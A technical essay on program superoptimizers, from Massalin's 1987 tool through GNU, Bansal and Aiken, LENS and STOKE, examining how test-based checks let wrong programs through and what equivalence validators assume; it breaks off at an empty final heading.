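*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a tool for the Motorola 68020 processor. The user supplies a target program in machine code and chooses a subset of the processor's instructions. The tool generates every sequence of one instruction from that subset, then every sequence of two, and so on. It prints the first sequence that matches the target and stops. If the matching is reliable, that sequence is the shortest program the subset allows.

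One target was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler produced nine instructions for it, and clever programmers could manage six. The tool found a four-instruction version with no jumps. This version uses the carry flag, a bit in which the processor records a carry or a borrow.

1. Double x. The top bit of x, which is 1 if x is negative, moves into the carry flag.
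2. Subtract a second register from itself, then subtract the carry. This leaves −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register and subtract the carry. Massalin explains that this sets the carry flag if and only if the register was not zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

A negative x gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive x gives 0 + 1 = 1.

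The first version of the tool compared each candidate with the target using an exact Boolean check. It expressed the output of each program as logical operations on the input bits and compared the two expressions term by term. Instructions such as addition can produce around 2³¹ terms, so the tool checked only about 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of up to three instructions.

Massalin then added a test-based check before the Boolean one. The tool ran each candidate on a few inputs, chosen by hand so that a wrong program would probably fail on the first or second. For signum, the first three were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always returns the same answer, always returns the same sign or returns x. The tool then tried every number from −1024 to 1024. This check handled 50,000 programs a second, 1,250 times as many as the Boolean check.

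With it, the tool produced programs of 12 instructions in several hours. Five hours at that speed covers 900 million programs, which allows fewer than six choices for each of the 12 positions. According to Bansal and Aiken's *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), Massalin reached such lengths by restricting the search to 10 to 15 hand-chosen opcodes (types of instruction, such as "add", without their operands). The tool also skipped any sequence containing a piece that a shorter piece could replace, such as copying the same value to the same register twice.

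### How much the clean record proves

The original plan was to run the Boolean check on the few programs that passed the tests. Massalin found that these programs very rarely failed the check, and that most interesting programs were too large for it. The tool therefore ran without the check, and a person read each result. Massalin reported that "the author has yet to find an incorrect program".

The comparison between the two checks is the better evidence, but it covers only programs small enough for the Boolean check. For longer programs, the claim depends on people having read the code. The paper prints 18 programs but doesn't say how many anyone read. If people read only those 18 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%.

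There are also good reasons to expect few errors. Most of the targets were arithmetic functions whose output depends on many bits of the input. Most of the printed programs have no jumps, so every instruction runs on every input, and a mistake is less likely to be in a branch that the tests never reach.

For some targets, passing the tests could even prove a program correct. The printed programs that multiply by 29, 39, 156 and 625 use only copies, additions, subtractions and left shifts. Any program built from those operations, starting from x alone, computes c × x in 32-bit arithmetic for some constant c. Its output on x = 1 is c, so that single test rejects every incorrect program in the class.

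There were many signum tests, but they were weak because all the inputs were small. The 68020 has a 16-bit version of the first instruction, which doubles only the lower half of the register and takes the carry from the top of that half. For every number from −1024 to 1024, the top bit of the lower half is the same as the sign bit, so substituting this version gives a program that passes all the tests. That program returns −1 instead of 1 for 40,000 and is wrong on half of all 32-bit inputs, so a few random tests would have eliminated it. If the chosen subset included the 16-bit instruction, the tool could have printed this program instead of the correct one, since both have four instructions and the tool stops at the first match.

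Reading the program helps, but a reader can miss the same inputs that the tests miss. Doubling −2³¹ in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0. According to the published explanation, step 3 sets the carry only when the register is not zero, so the program would return −2 for this input. It actually returns −1, because step 2 leaves the carry flag set and subtracting that carry from 0 in step 3 sets it again. The program is correct, but the explanation doesn't hold for this input.

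A program can also be correct only for the inputs its author intended. Massalin gives a seven-instruction program that divides a number from 0 to 99 by 10 and drops the remainder. Running it on all 100 inputs proves it correct for that range, but at 103 an intermediate sum no longer fits in 8 bits, and the program returns 6 instead of 10.

Neither check worked for programs that use memory. Even 256 bytes of memory have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible contents, far too many for the Boolean check, and Massalin described the results of testing programs that use pointers as inconclusive. The tool worked best when restricted to register-to-register instructions.

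### The GNU superoptimizer

*Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) describes a successor that supports several processor families. The user picks a goal, such as "1 if a equals 0, otherwise 0", from a list of functions written in C. The tool also simulates each processor's instructions in C, so it doesn't have to run on the processor it generates code for.

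The tool draws random inputs and builds sequences one instruction at a time, calculating each result as it goes. It discards any sequence whose final value differs from the goal's. Sequences that match go through a longer test, first on some typical values and then on more random ones. The tool prints those that pass, without trying to prove them correct.

The typical values are essential for goals like this one. A program that always returns 0 is wrong only when a is 0, an input that random tests almost never include. Without a 0 among the tests, the tool would print such a program, because it is shorter than any correct one. The correct program that Granlund and Kenner found for IBM's RS/6000 processor has two instructions. The first computes −a and sets the carry flag only if a is 0. The second adds a and the carry to −a, which leaves the carry. This explanation covers every input, and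 a person can work it out in a minute for a program this short.

They added such sequences to GCC, the GNU C compiler, to replace slow conditional jumps. For all 16 comparisons they tried, they found code of at most three instructions, which surprised some of the processor's designers. A wrong sequence in GCC would have done more damage than one in a single hand-written routine, because the compiler could have put it into any program it compiled.

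The README file that GNU distributes with the tool warns that sequences "might be incorrect with a very small probability" and tells users always to check them. The author adds that he has never encountered an incorrect one. *Superoptimizer* (Gschwind, 1993), a newsgroup post, quotes a version of the file with the same warning and claim. This record is reassuring for the short sequences the tool could find. The practical limit was about five instructions in most cases, and the longest sequence it ever produced, with seven, took several weeks.

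According to the README, the tool may also simulate some instructions incorrectly. More tests can't reveal such an error because they run on the same simulation, and a proof based on the same description of the processor can't reveal it either. Massalin avoided this problem by running candidates on the real machine.

Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001) objected in *Denali* that "passing tests is not the same as being correct" and that preparing the tests was a burden on the user. Their tool, Denali, starts from the expression the code should compute and rewrites it using a list of known equalities. For 4a + 1, the list includes the facts that 4 is 2², that multiplying by 2ⁿ is the same as shifting left by n places, and that the Alpha processor has an instruction that multiplies by 4 and adds. Every program Denali finds this way is correct if the listed facts are true. But it can't find a program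 that depends on an unlisted fact, which is why Bansal and Aiken preferred exhaustive search.

### Fingerprints, tests and a proof

Bansal and Aiken wanted a table of replacements that a compiler could look up quickly, so they optimized thousands of targets at once. Their tool collected the targets from existing programs and searched for more efficient equivalents using about 300 Intel x86 opcodes, including those that read and write memory. Every candidate had to pass three checks.

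1. The tool runs the candidate on two random machine states, meaning the contents of the registers and a small area of memory. It condenses the results into a single number, the fingerprint. If no target has the same fingerprint, it discards the candidate.
2. If there is a match, it runs the candidate and the target on 18 more states. In one of these every bit is 0, in another every bit is 1, and the other 16 are random.
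3. If they agree on all 18, it translates both into logical formulas and asks a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, whether any starting state makes them differ.

The fingerprint allows a search for thousands of targets at once, because one lookup compares a candidate with all of them. The search space contains about 162 billion three-instruction sequences. Skipping those that differ only in the names of registers and constants leaves 8.6 billion, and removing instructions that duplicate more efficient ones leaves 3.11 billion. Fingerprinting these takes less than two hours at the reported rate of 500,000 sequences a second.

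Bansal and Aiken don't report how many candidates survived each check, but they say that, contrary to Massalin's experience, "a number of pairs" passed the tests and failed the proof. One common cause was a comparison that came out false on every test. Suppose the target sets a register to 1 if r0 + 1 equals r1, and to 0 otherwise. When every bit is 0, the target compares 1 with 0. When every bit is 1, r0 + 1 wraps round to 0, which is compared with a register full of 1s. The random states almost never produce a match either. A rewrite that always returns 0 therefore almost always passes all 18 tests, but it is wrong for r0 = 4 and r1 = 5.

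Memory accesses also let wrong rewrites pass the tests. Suppose the target stores a value at one address and then loads from another, and the rewrite loads first. The two give the same result unless the addresses are equal, which almost never happened in the tests. The SAT check covers this case because its formulas allow any two addresses to be equal unless the tool has information that they differ.

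The two experiences are more compatible than they seem. By the estimate above, Bansal and Aiken's search covered only a few times more sequences than a five-hour run of Massalin's tool. But each sequence could match any of thousands of targets, which gave far more chances for a false match. Comparisons and memory accesses also produce the rare errors that tests miss. Bansal and Aiken had a solver, too, which could recognise a wrong program when a person might not. In a footnote, they say that Massalin never implemented a complete check, which doesn't fit the 1987 paper's account of the Boolean check in the tool's first version.

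The proof was worth the roughly two weeks it took to write formulas for the processor's instructions. The finished database held around 3,000 replacements for reducing code size and 2,100 for speed. On a standard set of benchmark programs, the tool made 28,593 replacements, and 18,679 of them came from a handful of entries that it used more than 1,000 times each. One incorrect entry among those would have put the same error into the code more than 1,000 times.

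### LENS: splitting only the group that passes

A superoptimizer can also use tests to group partial programs that behave alike and treat each group as a single program. Suppose the target computes x² + 1 and a candidate has two steps. The second step can be "add 1", "double" or "subtract 1". The first test is x = 2, where the right answer is 5.

| First step | Result for x = 2 | Result for x = 3 |
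|---|---|---|
| x + x | 4 | 6 |
| x × x | 4 | 9 |
| x + 2 | 4 | 5 |
| the constant 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x | 2 | 3 |
| the constant 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the first test, the six first steps form two groups, one that gives 4 and one that gives 2. No second step turns 2 into 5, so the tool can discard the last two rows together. Adding 1 turns 4 into 5, so four programs pass. If the tool sends (x + x) + 1 to the solver, it might get the counterexample x = 3, where the target gives 10 and the candidate gives 7.

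At this point, earlier tools restarted the search with both tests. The last two rows now give different results, 3 and 2, so these tools would explore them again separately, even though the first test had already ruled out both. *Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) avoids this with an algorithm called LENS, which applies the new test only to programs that passed all the earlier ones. Here it splits the group that gave 4 into four groups, with results 6, 9, 5 and 4. Only 9 leads to 10, which leaves the program x × x + 1.

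LENS also searches forward from the test inputs and backward from the required outputs, looking for an instruction that joins the two. Working backward is hard because many inputs can give the same output. A given sum can come from 2³² pairs of inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, but from only 16 in 4-bit arithmetic. LENS therefore searches with 4-bit numbers and uses a solver to check candidates at that width. It accepts a candidate only after a second equivalence check at full width.

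The 4-bit search could produce a program that is wrong at 32 bits, but the second check rejects it, as in the synthesizer that starts with 8-bit programs. LENS can still miss a correct program, because a program that is right at 32 bits may be wrong at 4, and because LENS has to guess which full-size constants the 4-bit ones stand for.

Phothilimthana and colleagues removed these features one after another and counted how many of 22 benchmark problems each version solved. Each row of the table also lacks the features removed in the rows above it.

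| Version | Problems solved | Average time compared with LENS |
|---|---|---|
| Complete LENS | 20 | 1 |
| Without the backward search | 13 | 2.7 times as long |
| Without the 4-bit search | 12 | 5.2 times as long |
| Without splitting only the passing group | 11 | 11 times as long |

The backward search accounted for most of the additional problems solved. Splitting only the passing group roughly halved the time but solved just one more problem.

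Even so, LENS couldn't produce programs of more than five instructions for ARM processors, so Phothilimthana and colleagues used it to optimize short windows within longer programs. They checked each rewrite together with the surrounding code, which permits rewrites that would be wrong on their own. In one example, earlier instructions set the register r1 to 0 or 1, and a later instruction clears every bit of r1 except the last. The tool can delete the later instruction because it has no effect there, but the deletion would be wrong in a program where r1 could hold 5.

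## STOKE: random search guided by test cases

Exhaustive search limits a superoptimizer to very short programs or a small set of opcodes. STOKE, which Schkufza and colleagues built to optimize code for 64-bit x86 processors, searches at random instead. It repeatedly makes a random edit to its current program, scores the result and decides whether to keep the edit, until its time runs out. The processor has nearly 400 opcodes. Even 300 of them form about 10²⁷ sequences of 11 instructions, before counting the choice of registers, so any search of that space can only sample it.

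STOKE's best-known result is an 11-instruction rewrite of the Montgomery multiplication routine in OpenSSL's library for very large numbers. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized compiler output. The rewrite was 16 lines shorter than GCC's fully optimized code, ran 1.6 times as fast, and slightly beat an expert's handwritten version. GCC's code builds a 128-bit product from four multiplications, while the rewrite uses the single x86 instruction that computes the whole product. According to Schkufza and colleagues, no series of short local improvements turns GCC's code into STOKE's.

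### Scoring wrong programs

STOKE searches for the rewrite with the lowest cost, which is the sum of a correctness term and a speed term. The speed term adds up the latencies of the rewrite's instructions (the time each takes to deliver its result) and compares the total with the target's. The 2012 preprint prints this term as the target's total minus the rewrite's, which would reward slow code, so the intended order must be the reverse. Because the estimate ignores the fact that instructions can run in parallel, STOKE finishes by timing every rewrite whose cost is within 20% of the lowest and returns the fastest.

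STOKE has an equivalence checker, which Schkufza and colleagues call the validator. It could compute the correctness term by running the validator on every candidate and assigning 0 if the validator proves equivalence and 1 otherwise. But the validator is far slower than the tests. In the 30 minutes Schkufza and colleagues allowed for a search, one processor could validate fewer than 180,000 candidates or run all 32 tests on about 28 million.

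A cost of 0 or 1 would also give the search no direction, because a program with one small mistake would have the same cost as a random string of instructions. So STOKE runs each candidate on the tests and counts the output bits that differ from the target's. On the input (1, 4), max returns 4, which is 100 in binary, and the spurious "return x" returns 1, which is 001. Two bits differ, so this test adds 2 to the cost. The count doesn't depend on the numerical size of the error. For example, 7 and 8 differ in four bits, while 0 and 2⁴⁰ differ in one.

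STOKE generates its tests by running the target. The user supplies a small program that calls the target, and STOKE draws random inputs for the call and records the contents of the registers and memory before and after the target runs. Unless the user says otherwise, each input is a uniformly random string of bits. The user must specify a range for inputs that serve as memory addresses, so that the addresses are legal. Each candidate runs in a sandbox that allows it to read only the memory the target read. If the candidate tries to read other memory, divides by zero or uses a register that holds no defined value, the sandbox supplies a zero and STOKE adds a penalty of 1 or 2 to the cost.

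A stricter version of this count looks only at the register that should hold the answer, so it may find every bit wrong when a program computes the right value but leaves it in the wrong register. The improved count looks at every register of the same width, takes the closest match, and adds 3 if the match is in the wrong place. A correct 64-bit answer in the wrong register then adds 3 to the cost per test instead of up to 64. On Montgomery multiplication, the search reached zero cost with the improved count, while in the same time it did only slightly better than random search with the strict one. The improved count can't make a wrong program pass, because the penalty keeps the cost above zero until the answer is in the right place.

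### Random edits and the rule for keeping them

A STOKE program has 50 slots, each of which holds an instruction or nothing. At each step, STOKE chooses one of four edits.

| Edit | What it does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Opcode | Replaces an instruction's opcode with another that takes the same kinds of operand, such as "add" with "subtract" | 0.16 |
| Operand | Replaces one operand with another of the same type, such as one register with another | 0.5 |
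| Swap | Exchanges two instructions | 0.16 |
| Instruction | Replaces a whole instruction with a random one, or empties the slot | 0.16 |

The printed probabilities add up to 0.98, presumably because 0.16 is a rounded 1/6. Instruction edits alone can turn any program into any other, given enough steps, and each edit is as likely as its reverse.

If an edit lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged, STOKE keeps it. If the edit raises the cost from c to c\*, STOKE keeps it with probability

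e^(−β(c\* − c)),

where β is a constant that Schkufza and colleagues set to 0.1. This is the Metropolis rule, from a family of methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling.

| Increase in cost | Chance of keeping the edit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 100 | 1 in 22,000 |

The rule lets the search move through slightly worse programs to reach better ones. In the long run, it visits each program in proportion to e^(−β × cost), so it visits the lowest-cost programs most often. Half an hour may be far too short to reach this long-run behavior. STOKE also can't prove that no better program exists, as an exhaustive search can for short programs.

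The exponent should contain the difference between the costs, because dividing e^(−βc\*) by e^(−βc) gives e^(−β(c\* − c)). The preprint has the ratio c\*/c instead. With the ratio, STOKE would sometimes reject an edit that halves the cost, although according to the text it always accepts improvements, and the formula would be undefined when c is 0. A later formula in the same paper uses the difference. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, who modified STOKE's code, also give a rule that reduces to the difference in *Learning to Superoptimize Programs* (2016).

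STOKE picks new opcodes uniformly at random, so a program made entirely of bit operations is as likely to receive a floating-point instruction as a shift. Bunel and colleagues used earlier searches to learn better probabilities for choosing edits. On held-out versions of a standard set of bit-manipulation problems, the best rewrite found with the learned probabilities had a cost-function value averaging 32% of the starting program's, compared with 54% for uniform choices.

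The acceptance rule also lets STOKE run fewer tests. STOKE draws its random number p before it runs the candidate, then calculates the highest cost it would accept, c − ln(p)/β, where c is the current cost. If c is 20 and p is 0.5, the limit is about 27. A candidate that produces random 64-bit values gets about 32 bits wrong on the first test, so STOKE rejects it without running the rest. On Montgomery multiplication, stopping early almost tripled the number of candidates evaluated per second.

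### Synthesis and optimization

An early version of STOKE started from the compiler's unoptimized code and reached roughly the quality of GCC's optimized code, but it rarely matched expert-written code. Unoptimized and optimized compiler output usually follow the same method, and a series of small edits can turn one into the other. To reach a different method, the search would have to build the new code beside the old, with a worse score at every step, and delete the old code only at the end. The Metropolis rule allows this, but the chance of it happening in a reasonable time is negligible.

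Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. Synthesis starts from a random sequence of instructions, ignores speed, and aims only for a correctness cost of 0. Optimization starts from programs already known to be correct, which are the target and any that synthesis found, and uses both the correctness and speed terms. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

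Most of the problems were 25 small functions from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of tricks for manipulating bits. One of them moves x to the next of three values, so that a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a. The book's version avoids branches with a chain of masks and exclusive-ors, and GCC translated it literally. STOKE found a five-instruction version that compares x with c and then with a, and uses conditional moves to choose the result. The book's trick was meant to replace this obvious method on processors without conditional moves.

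Synthesis works when the search can find a correct program piece by piece. On Montgomery multiplication, the share of the candidate program's instructions that also appear in the final program rose as the cost fell.

Because STOKE adds wrong bits and latency into one score during optimization, a wrong program can score better than every correct one. The documentation for StanfordPL's *STOKE*, the public release of the code, shows this in a tutorial on counting the 1s in a 64-bit number. At one point in the search, the lowest score so far is 9, for a program that clears one bit of the input with a single instruction and then returns. That program is wrong, and the lowest score for a program that passes the tests is 15. STOKE keeps track of both programs. The search may pass through wrong programs, but STOKE reports only programs that have no test errors and have passed its final check.

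### A wrong program that scores well

Synthesis failed on three of the *Hacker's Delight* problems. One was to round a number up to the next power of two, so that 37 becomes 64. The correct answer always has a single 1 among its bits, so a program that always returns zero gets only 32 bits wrong over 32 tests, while a program that returns random 64-bit values gets about 1,000 wrong. A search that starts from random instructions and favors fewer wrong bits will therefore quickly settle on returning zero, or something close to it.

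Getting from there to a correct program is very hard. The usual method subtracts 1, copies the highest 1 into every lower position, and adds 1. For an input of one billion, the right answer is 2³⁰. Without the final addition, the method gives 2³⁰ − 1, which is wrong in each of the lowest 31 bits. On 32 inputs of that size, a program that lacks only its last instruction therefore has a cost of 32 × 31 = 992. The chance that STOKE accepts a move from a cost of 32 to a cost of 992 is about 1 in 10⁴¹.

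Allowing answers in other registers doesn't solve this. STOKE could leave the zero in place and build the correct program in spare registers, since synthesis ignores speed. But with the published penalty of 3 per test, a correct answer in the wrong register gets a total penalty of 96 over the 32 tests, which is worse than the score for returning zero, so the new code doesn't improve the score until its result is in the right register.

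Schkufza and colleagues attribute the other two failures to the search getting stuck on the program that returns its input unchanged, or on something close to it. One problem asks for the next higher number with the same number of 1s in binary. For example, 25 (11001) is followed by 26 (11010). They describe such wrong answers as off by a single bit, but two different numbers with the same number of 1s always differ in at least two bits. The other problem is to exchange two groups of bits within a word.

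On all three problems, the optimization phase started from only the target and found code comparable to the compiler's, which Schkufza and colleagues believe to be optimal. They expect STOKE to do worse on other problems of this kind and to need a better cost function for them. The extreme case is a program that reduces a long calculation to yes or no, because the search can measure progress only by a single bit of output.

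A program that always returns zero fails all 32 tests, so STOKE never sends it to the validator or returns it. It still harms the search, which stays near this program because it scores well. It isn't spurious, because a spurious program has a test cost of exactly 0. More scoring on the same tests cannot distinguish a spurious program from a correct one.

### When a program passes every test

STOKE runs the validator only when the test cost reaches 0. The combined correctness term works as follows.

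1. If the tests show any errors, the term is the number of wrong bits plus the penalties.
2. If the tests show none, STOKE runs the validator. The term is 0 if the validator proves the rewrite equivalent to the target, and 1 if it doesn't.
3. If the validator finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests.

The last step makes STOKE a form of CEGIS in which a random search proposes the programs. Adding a test changes the cost function during the search, so a program with a cost of 0 on 32 tests may have a higher cost on 33.

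A rewrite of the absolute-value routine that omits the overflow check passes 32 random tests, so the validator runs and returns −2³¹ as a counterexample. On that input the target gives 2³¹ − 1 and the rewrite gives −2³¹. All 32 bits differ, so the error now adds 32 to the rewrite's cost. If dropping the check saves three units of latency, the wrong program's cost is 29 higher than the correct one's, and STOKE accepts the edit that drops the check about once in 18 tries.

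Some counterexamples have much less effect. Suppose the target returns 1 if its 64-bit input is 0, and 0 otherwise. A program that always returns 0 passes every random test, so the validator returns the input 0 as a counterexample. With that test added, the program gets one bit wrong on one of 33 tests, for a total cost of 1. As in the power-of-two problem, the program's cost is very low and no partly correct programs lead away from it. The counterexample therefore prevents STOKE from accepting the program but hardly pushes the search away from it.

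Schkufza and colleagues say that the number of failed validations needed to build a reliable test set is "quite low" in practice, but they don't report how many failures occurred on any benchmark or which counterexamples the validator found. The searches finished within their time limits, but this is weak evidence, because a validator that checks 50 candidates a second could reject 90,000 of them in half an hour. The claim is still plausible, because a few counterexamples were usually enough in Solar-Lezama's experiments, and most of the *Hacker's Delight* functions depend on many bits of their input, so random tests expose most mistakes.

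The tests alone guarantee very little, because the Occam bound depends on the number of programs that STOKE could reach. If each of the 50 slots could hold 10,000 different instructions, there would be 10²⁰⁰ programs. With 32 tests, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 14, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

StanfordPL's tutorial gives an example of a spurious program that STOKE produces. The target counts the 1s in a 64-bit number with a loop. STOKE replaces the loop with a single instruction, popcntq, which cuts the running time of the whole program from 1.05 seconds to 0.13. But x86 also has popcntl, which counts only the 1s in the lower 32 bits. If no test uses a number that needs more than 32 bits, STOKE sometimes returns popcntl instead.

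A single uniformly random 64-bit input has only a one in 4.3 billion chance of failing to reveal the popcntl error. Tests recorded during ordinary use can miss it much more easily. A program that calls the function on every number up to ten million never uses more than 24 bits, so StanfordPL's tutorial includes some larger arguments.

With the tutorial's default settings, STOKE doesn't prove that its result is correct. The search scores candidates on 8 tests, and STOKE then checks the result on 1,016 held-out tests. If all 1,024 tests come from a run on small numbers, the held-out tests will miss the popcntl error just as the first 8 do.

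The user can ask for the validator instead. On this target, it checks the loop only up to a chosen number of passes, which limits the inputs to roughly that many bits. StanfordPL's quick check stops at 8 and so would accept popcntl. A limit above 32 would reveal the error, and a limit of 64 gives a complete proof, but the running time grows exponentially with the limit. StanfordPL calls STOKE a research prototype and says nobody is actively working on the code.

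### What the validator assumes

Schkufza and colleagues call their validator sound for code without loops. In *Stochastic program optimization for x86_64 binaries*, Schkufza (2015) claims provable correctness only for loop-free code that doesn't use floating-point numbers. Like Bansal and Aiken's check, the validator uses formulas that allow any two memory addresses to be equal.

The validator makes two simplifications to keep the formulas manageable, and they carry opposite risks. The first concerns the stack, the memory where a function keeps its temporary values, which unoptimized compiler output uses constantly. The validator assumes that code refers to a stack location only as a fixed distance from the stack pointer, so it can treat each location as a separate named variable.

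The validator could accept a wrong rewrite if this assumption fails. Suppose the target stores 5 in a stack location and then loads a value through a pointer p, and the rewrite does the load first. If p points to that stack location, the target loads 5 and the rewrite loads the old value. A validator that treats the location as a private variable misses this case and would accept the rewrite. Compiler output normally satisfies the assumption unless the source program takes the address of a local variable. Schkufza and colleagues don't describe a check that the assumption holds. StanfordPL says the validator in the public release fully supports memory, including complicated overlaps between pointers.

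The second simplification concerns 64-bit multiplication and division. The solver failed to finish when a formula contained two or more of these operations, and some benchmarks contained four. The validator therefore treats each operation as an uninterpreted function, which means the solver can assume only that the same inputs always give the same result. If the solver proves two programs equal under that assumption, they are equal for any functions used in place of these operations, including real multiplication and division, so this simplification can't admit a wrong rewrite.

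The validator can reject correct rewrites. When it compares x × 2 with x + x, its solver can treat 1 × 2 as 7 and report x = 1 as a counterexample. STOKE would then add x = 1 to its tests, but both programs return 2 when run on that input, so the rewrite still passes every test and the validator can keep rejecting it.

The same rule should have blocked the Montgomery rewrite if the target also used four multiplications, because knowing only that the same inputs give the same result doesn't relate four small products to one large one. The preprint says that STOKE verified the rewrite automatically but doesn't explain how. Later versions of STOKE gave the solver a few special-purpose axioms about multiplication, which would explain such proofs. The check remains sound if the axioms are true, but a false one could let a wrong rewrite through.

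Another rewrite in the preprint looks wrong as printed. The target, a routine called SAXPY, multiplies four 32-bit integers from an array x by a constant a and adds four integers from an array y. The printed rewrite handles all four at once, but its instructions, pmullw and paddw, multiply and add 16-bit pieces. If a is 1, an element of x is 65,536 and the matching element of y is 0, the target gives 65,536 and the printed rewrite gives 0. The two agree when the numbers are not negative and the result is below 65,536. Random 32-bit tests would expose the error almost immediately, and a sound validator should refute the rewrite, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the listing. The search could also have missed the error if its tests used only small numbers, but a sound validator should still have caught it.

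Like the GNU superoptimizer, STOKE could accept a wrong program if it described an instruction incorrectly. *Stratified Synthesis* (2016), which Schkufza co-wrote, notes that many verification tools rely on correct models of x86-64 instructions. In the 2013 experiments, STOKE ran its tests in an emulator, so neither the tests nor the validator would have caught an error that the emulator shared with the validator's formulas.

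The user can also define equivalence too narrowly. STOKE compares only the live outputs, which are the registers and memory that later code will read. In the public release, the user lists the live registers. An x86 multiplication can leave the two halves of a 128-bit product in rdx and rax. If the user lists only rax, a rewrite that gets rax right but leaves garbage in rdx passes the tests, and the validator correctly proves that it matches the target on rax.

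## Superoptimization without a complete proof

Numerical software consists largely of loops and floating-point arithmetic, which STOKE's proofs don't cover. STOKE's developers, and later other researchers, applied superoptimization to such code anyway, using checks that either don't prove correctness for every input or prove a weaker claim.

### Allowing a rounding error

A floating-point number combines a sign, a fixed number of binary digits and a power of two, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In the 64-bit format, neighbours just above 1 are 2⁻⁵² apart. Just above 2⁵³ they are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³. Every operation rounds its result, so the rules of ordinary algebra can fail. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 and 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 give two different tiny numbers, neither of them zero. A rewrite that only reorders a sum can therefore give a different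 result from its target, and an exact equivalence check then has to reject it.

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken addressed this in *Stochastic Optimization of Floating-Point Programs with Tunable Precision* (2014) by letting the user set a tolerance in ulps ("units in the last place"). An ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at a given magnitude. With a tolerance of five ulps, a rewrite may return any floating-point number up to five steps away from the target's answer. A spurious program is then one that stays within the tolerance on every test but exceeds it on some other input.

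This also required a new measure of error for the search. STOKE's usual cost function counts differing bits, but 1 and the largest 64-bit floating-point number below it differ in 53 of their 64 bits. Counting bits would therefore score a nearly correct answer worse than random output, which gets about 32 bits wrong. The floating-point version measures distance in ulps and penalizes only the excess over the tolerance.

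Reduced-precision versions of functions in Intel's handwritten mathematics library ran up to six times as fast as the originals, and a physics simulation and a ray tracer each ran more than 30% faster overall.

### Searching for the worst input

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken could not prove most of these rewrites correct with the solvers of the time. Treating each operation as an unknown function, as STOKE's validator does with 64-bit multiplication, doesn't help, because it gives the solver no information about how far apart two results can be. So they kept each rewrite fixed and searched for the input that gave the largest error.

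1. Start from a random input in the range the user cares about, and measure the error there.
2. Propose a new input by adding a random amount to the current one.
3. Move to the new input if its error is larger. If the error is smaller, move only sometimes, and less often the bigger the drop.
4. Record the largest error seen, and continue until a stopping rule applies.

The search works well when the error changes smoothly, as it does when a rewrite replaces sin x with x − x³/6, which is close to sin x for small x.

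| Input x | Error of x − x³/6 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 480,000 ulps |
| 0.1 | about 6 billion ulps |
| 1 | about 73 trillion ulps |

Larger inputs have larger errors, so wherever the search begins, it moves to the edge of the allowed range and finds the maximum there. The table also shows why users set tolerances that sound enormous. An error of 480,000 ulps at 0.01 is still less than one part in ten billion.

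The stopping rule is the Geweke diagnostic, a standard test for random searches of this kind. It compares the average error early and late in the run. The two averages differ while the search is still moving toward larger errors. Once the difference is small enough to be explained by chance, the search stops, and the tool takes the largest error found as its estimate of the maximum.

This procedure is likely to miss an isolated error. If a rewrite is wrong only at x = 0, the error is zero on every other input, so nothing guides the search towards x = 0. If the search never tries that input, the early and late averages are both zero and the search counts as settled under the rule. The method is guaranteed to find the maximum only if the search runs forever, so Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken claim strong evidence of correctness but no formal guarantee.

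### Two wrong rewrites from Delft

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, Schaap (2022) tried the public release of STOKE on three small C functions and compared the results with GCC's. For each function, Schaap generated tests and ran the search five times. STOKE made one function, which looks for a root of a cubic polynomial, about 1% faster, but its rewrites of the other two were wrong.

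One of these was a floating-point version of signum, the function that Massalin's tool had optimized for integers. It should return 0 for an input of zero, but four of the five rewrites returned 1 and the other returned −1. They weren't significantly faster than GCC's code either. Only two of the format's 2⁶⁴ bit patterns, +0 and −0, represent zero, so 1,024 tests drawn at random from these patterns have about one chance in nine quadrillion of including a zero. Such tests are also unlike ordinary data, since only about 1% of them have a magnitude between 1/1024 and 1024.

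The other function, range_sum, adds up a given number of evenly spaced values from a starting point. In one of the five rounds, STOKE found a shorter loop that ran forever on some inputs. According to Schaap, this happened because STOKE replaced an integer loop variable with a floating-point one. Adding a small number to a large floating-point number can leave it unchanged after rounding, in which case the loop never reaches its end.

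The listing Schaap prints doesn't fit that explanation. Its loop exits only when an integer counter, which starts at 0, equals 1. On each pass, if the counter isn't 1, the code sets it to the number of steps and repeats the loop. The number of steps never changes, so the loop either exits on the second pass or runs forever.

| Number of steps | Correct result | Result of the printed rewrite |
|---|---|---|
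| 0 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | start | 2 × start |
| 2 or more | the sum of the values | never finishes |

The rewrite is right only when the loop doesn't run, so it would have failed nearly any test that entered the loop. The tests it passed must therefore have had step counts of zero or less. Random generation makes this likely. A random positive 32-bit count averages about a billion steps, and StanfordPL's sandbox halts programs that jump more than a set number of times. With a limit of 1,000 passes, only about one random count in four million would be positive and small enough to use. Schaap also suspects that the generator gives up on long loops. Because no test depended on the loop body and the cost function rewards removing slow instructions, the search would favor stripping it.

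A single test with two steps would have caught this error. Schaap used the fastest of STOKE's test generators, which fills the inputs with random values. StanfordPL also offers a generator that uses symbolic execution to produce a few tests for each path through the code up to a chosen bound. For range_sum, whose loop depends on an integer comparison, these tests should include runs of one and two steps.

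Schaap's results cover only three functions, so they don't measure how often floating-point STOKE is wrong. They do include faults that a search for the largest rounding error would tend to miss.

### Correct under a condition

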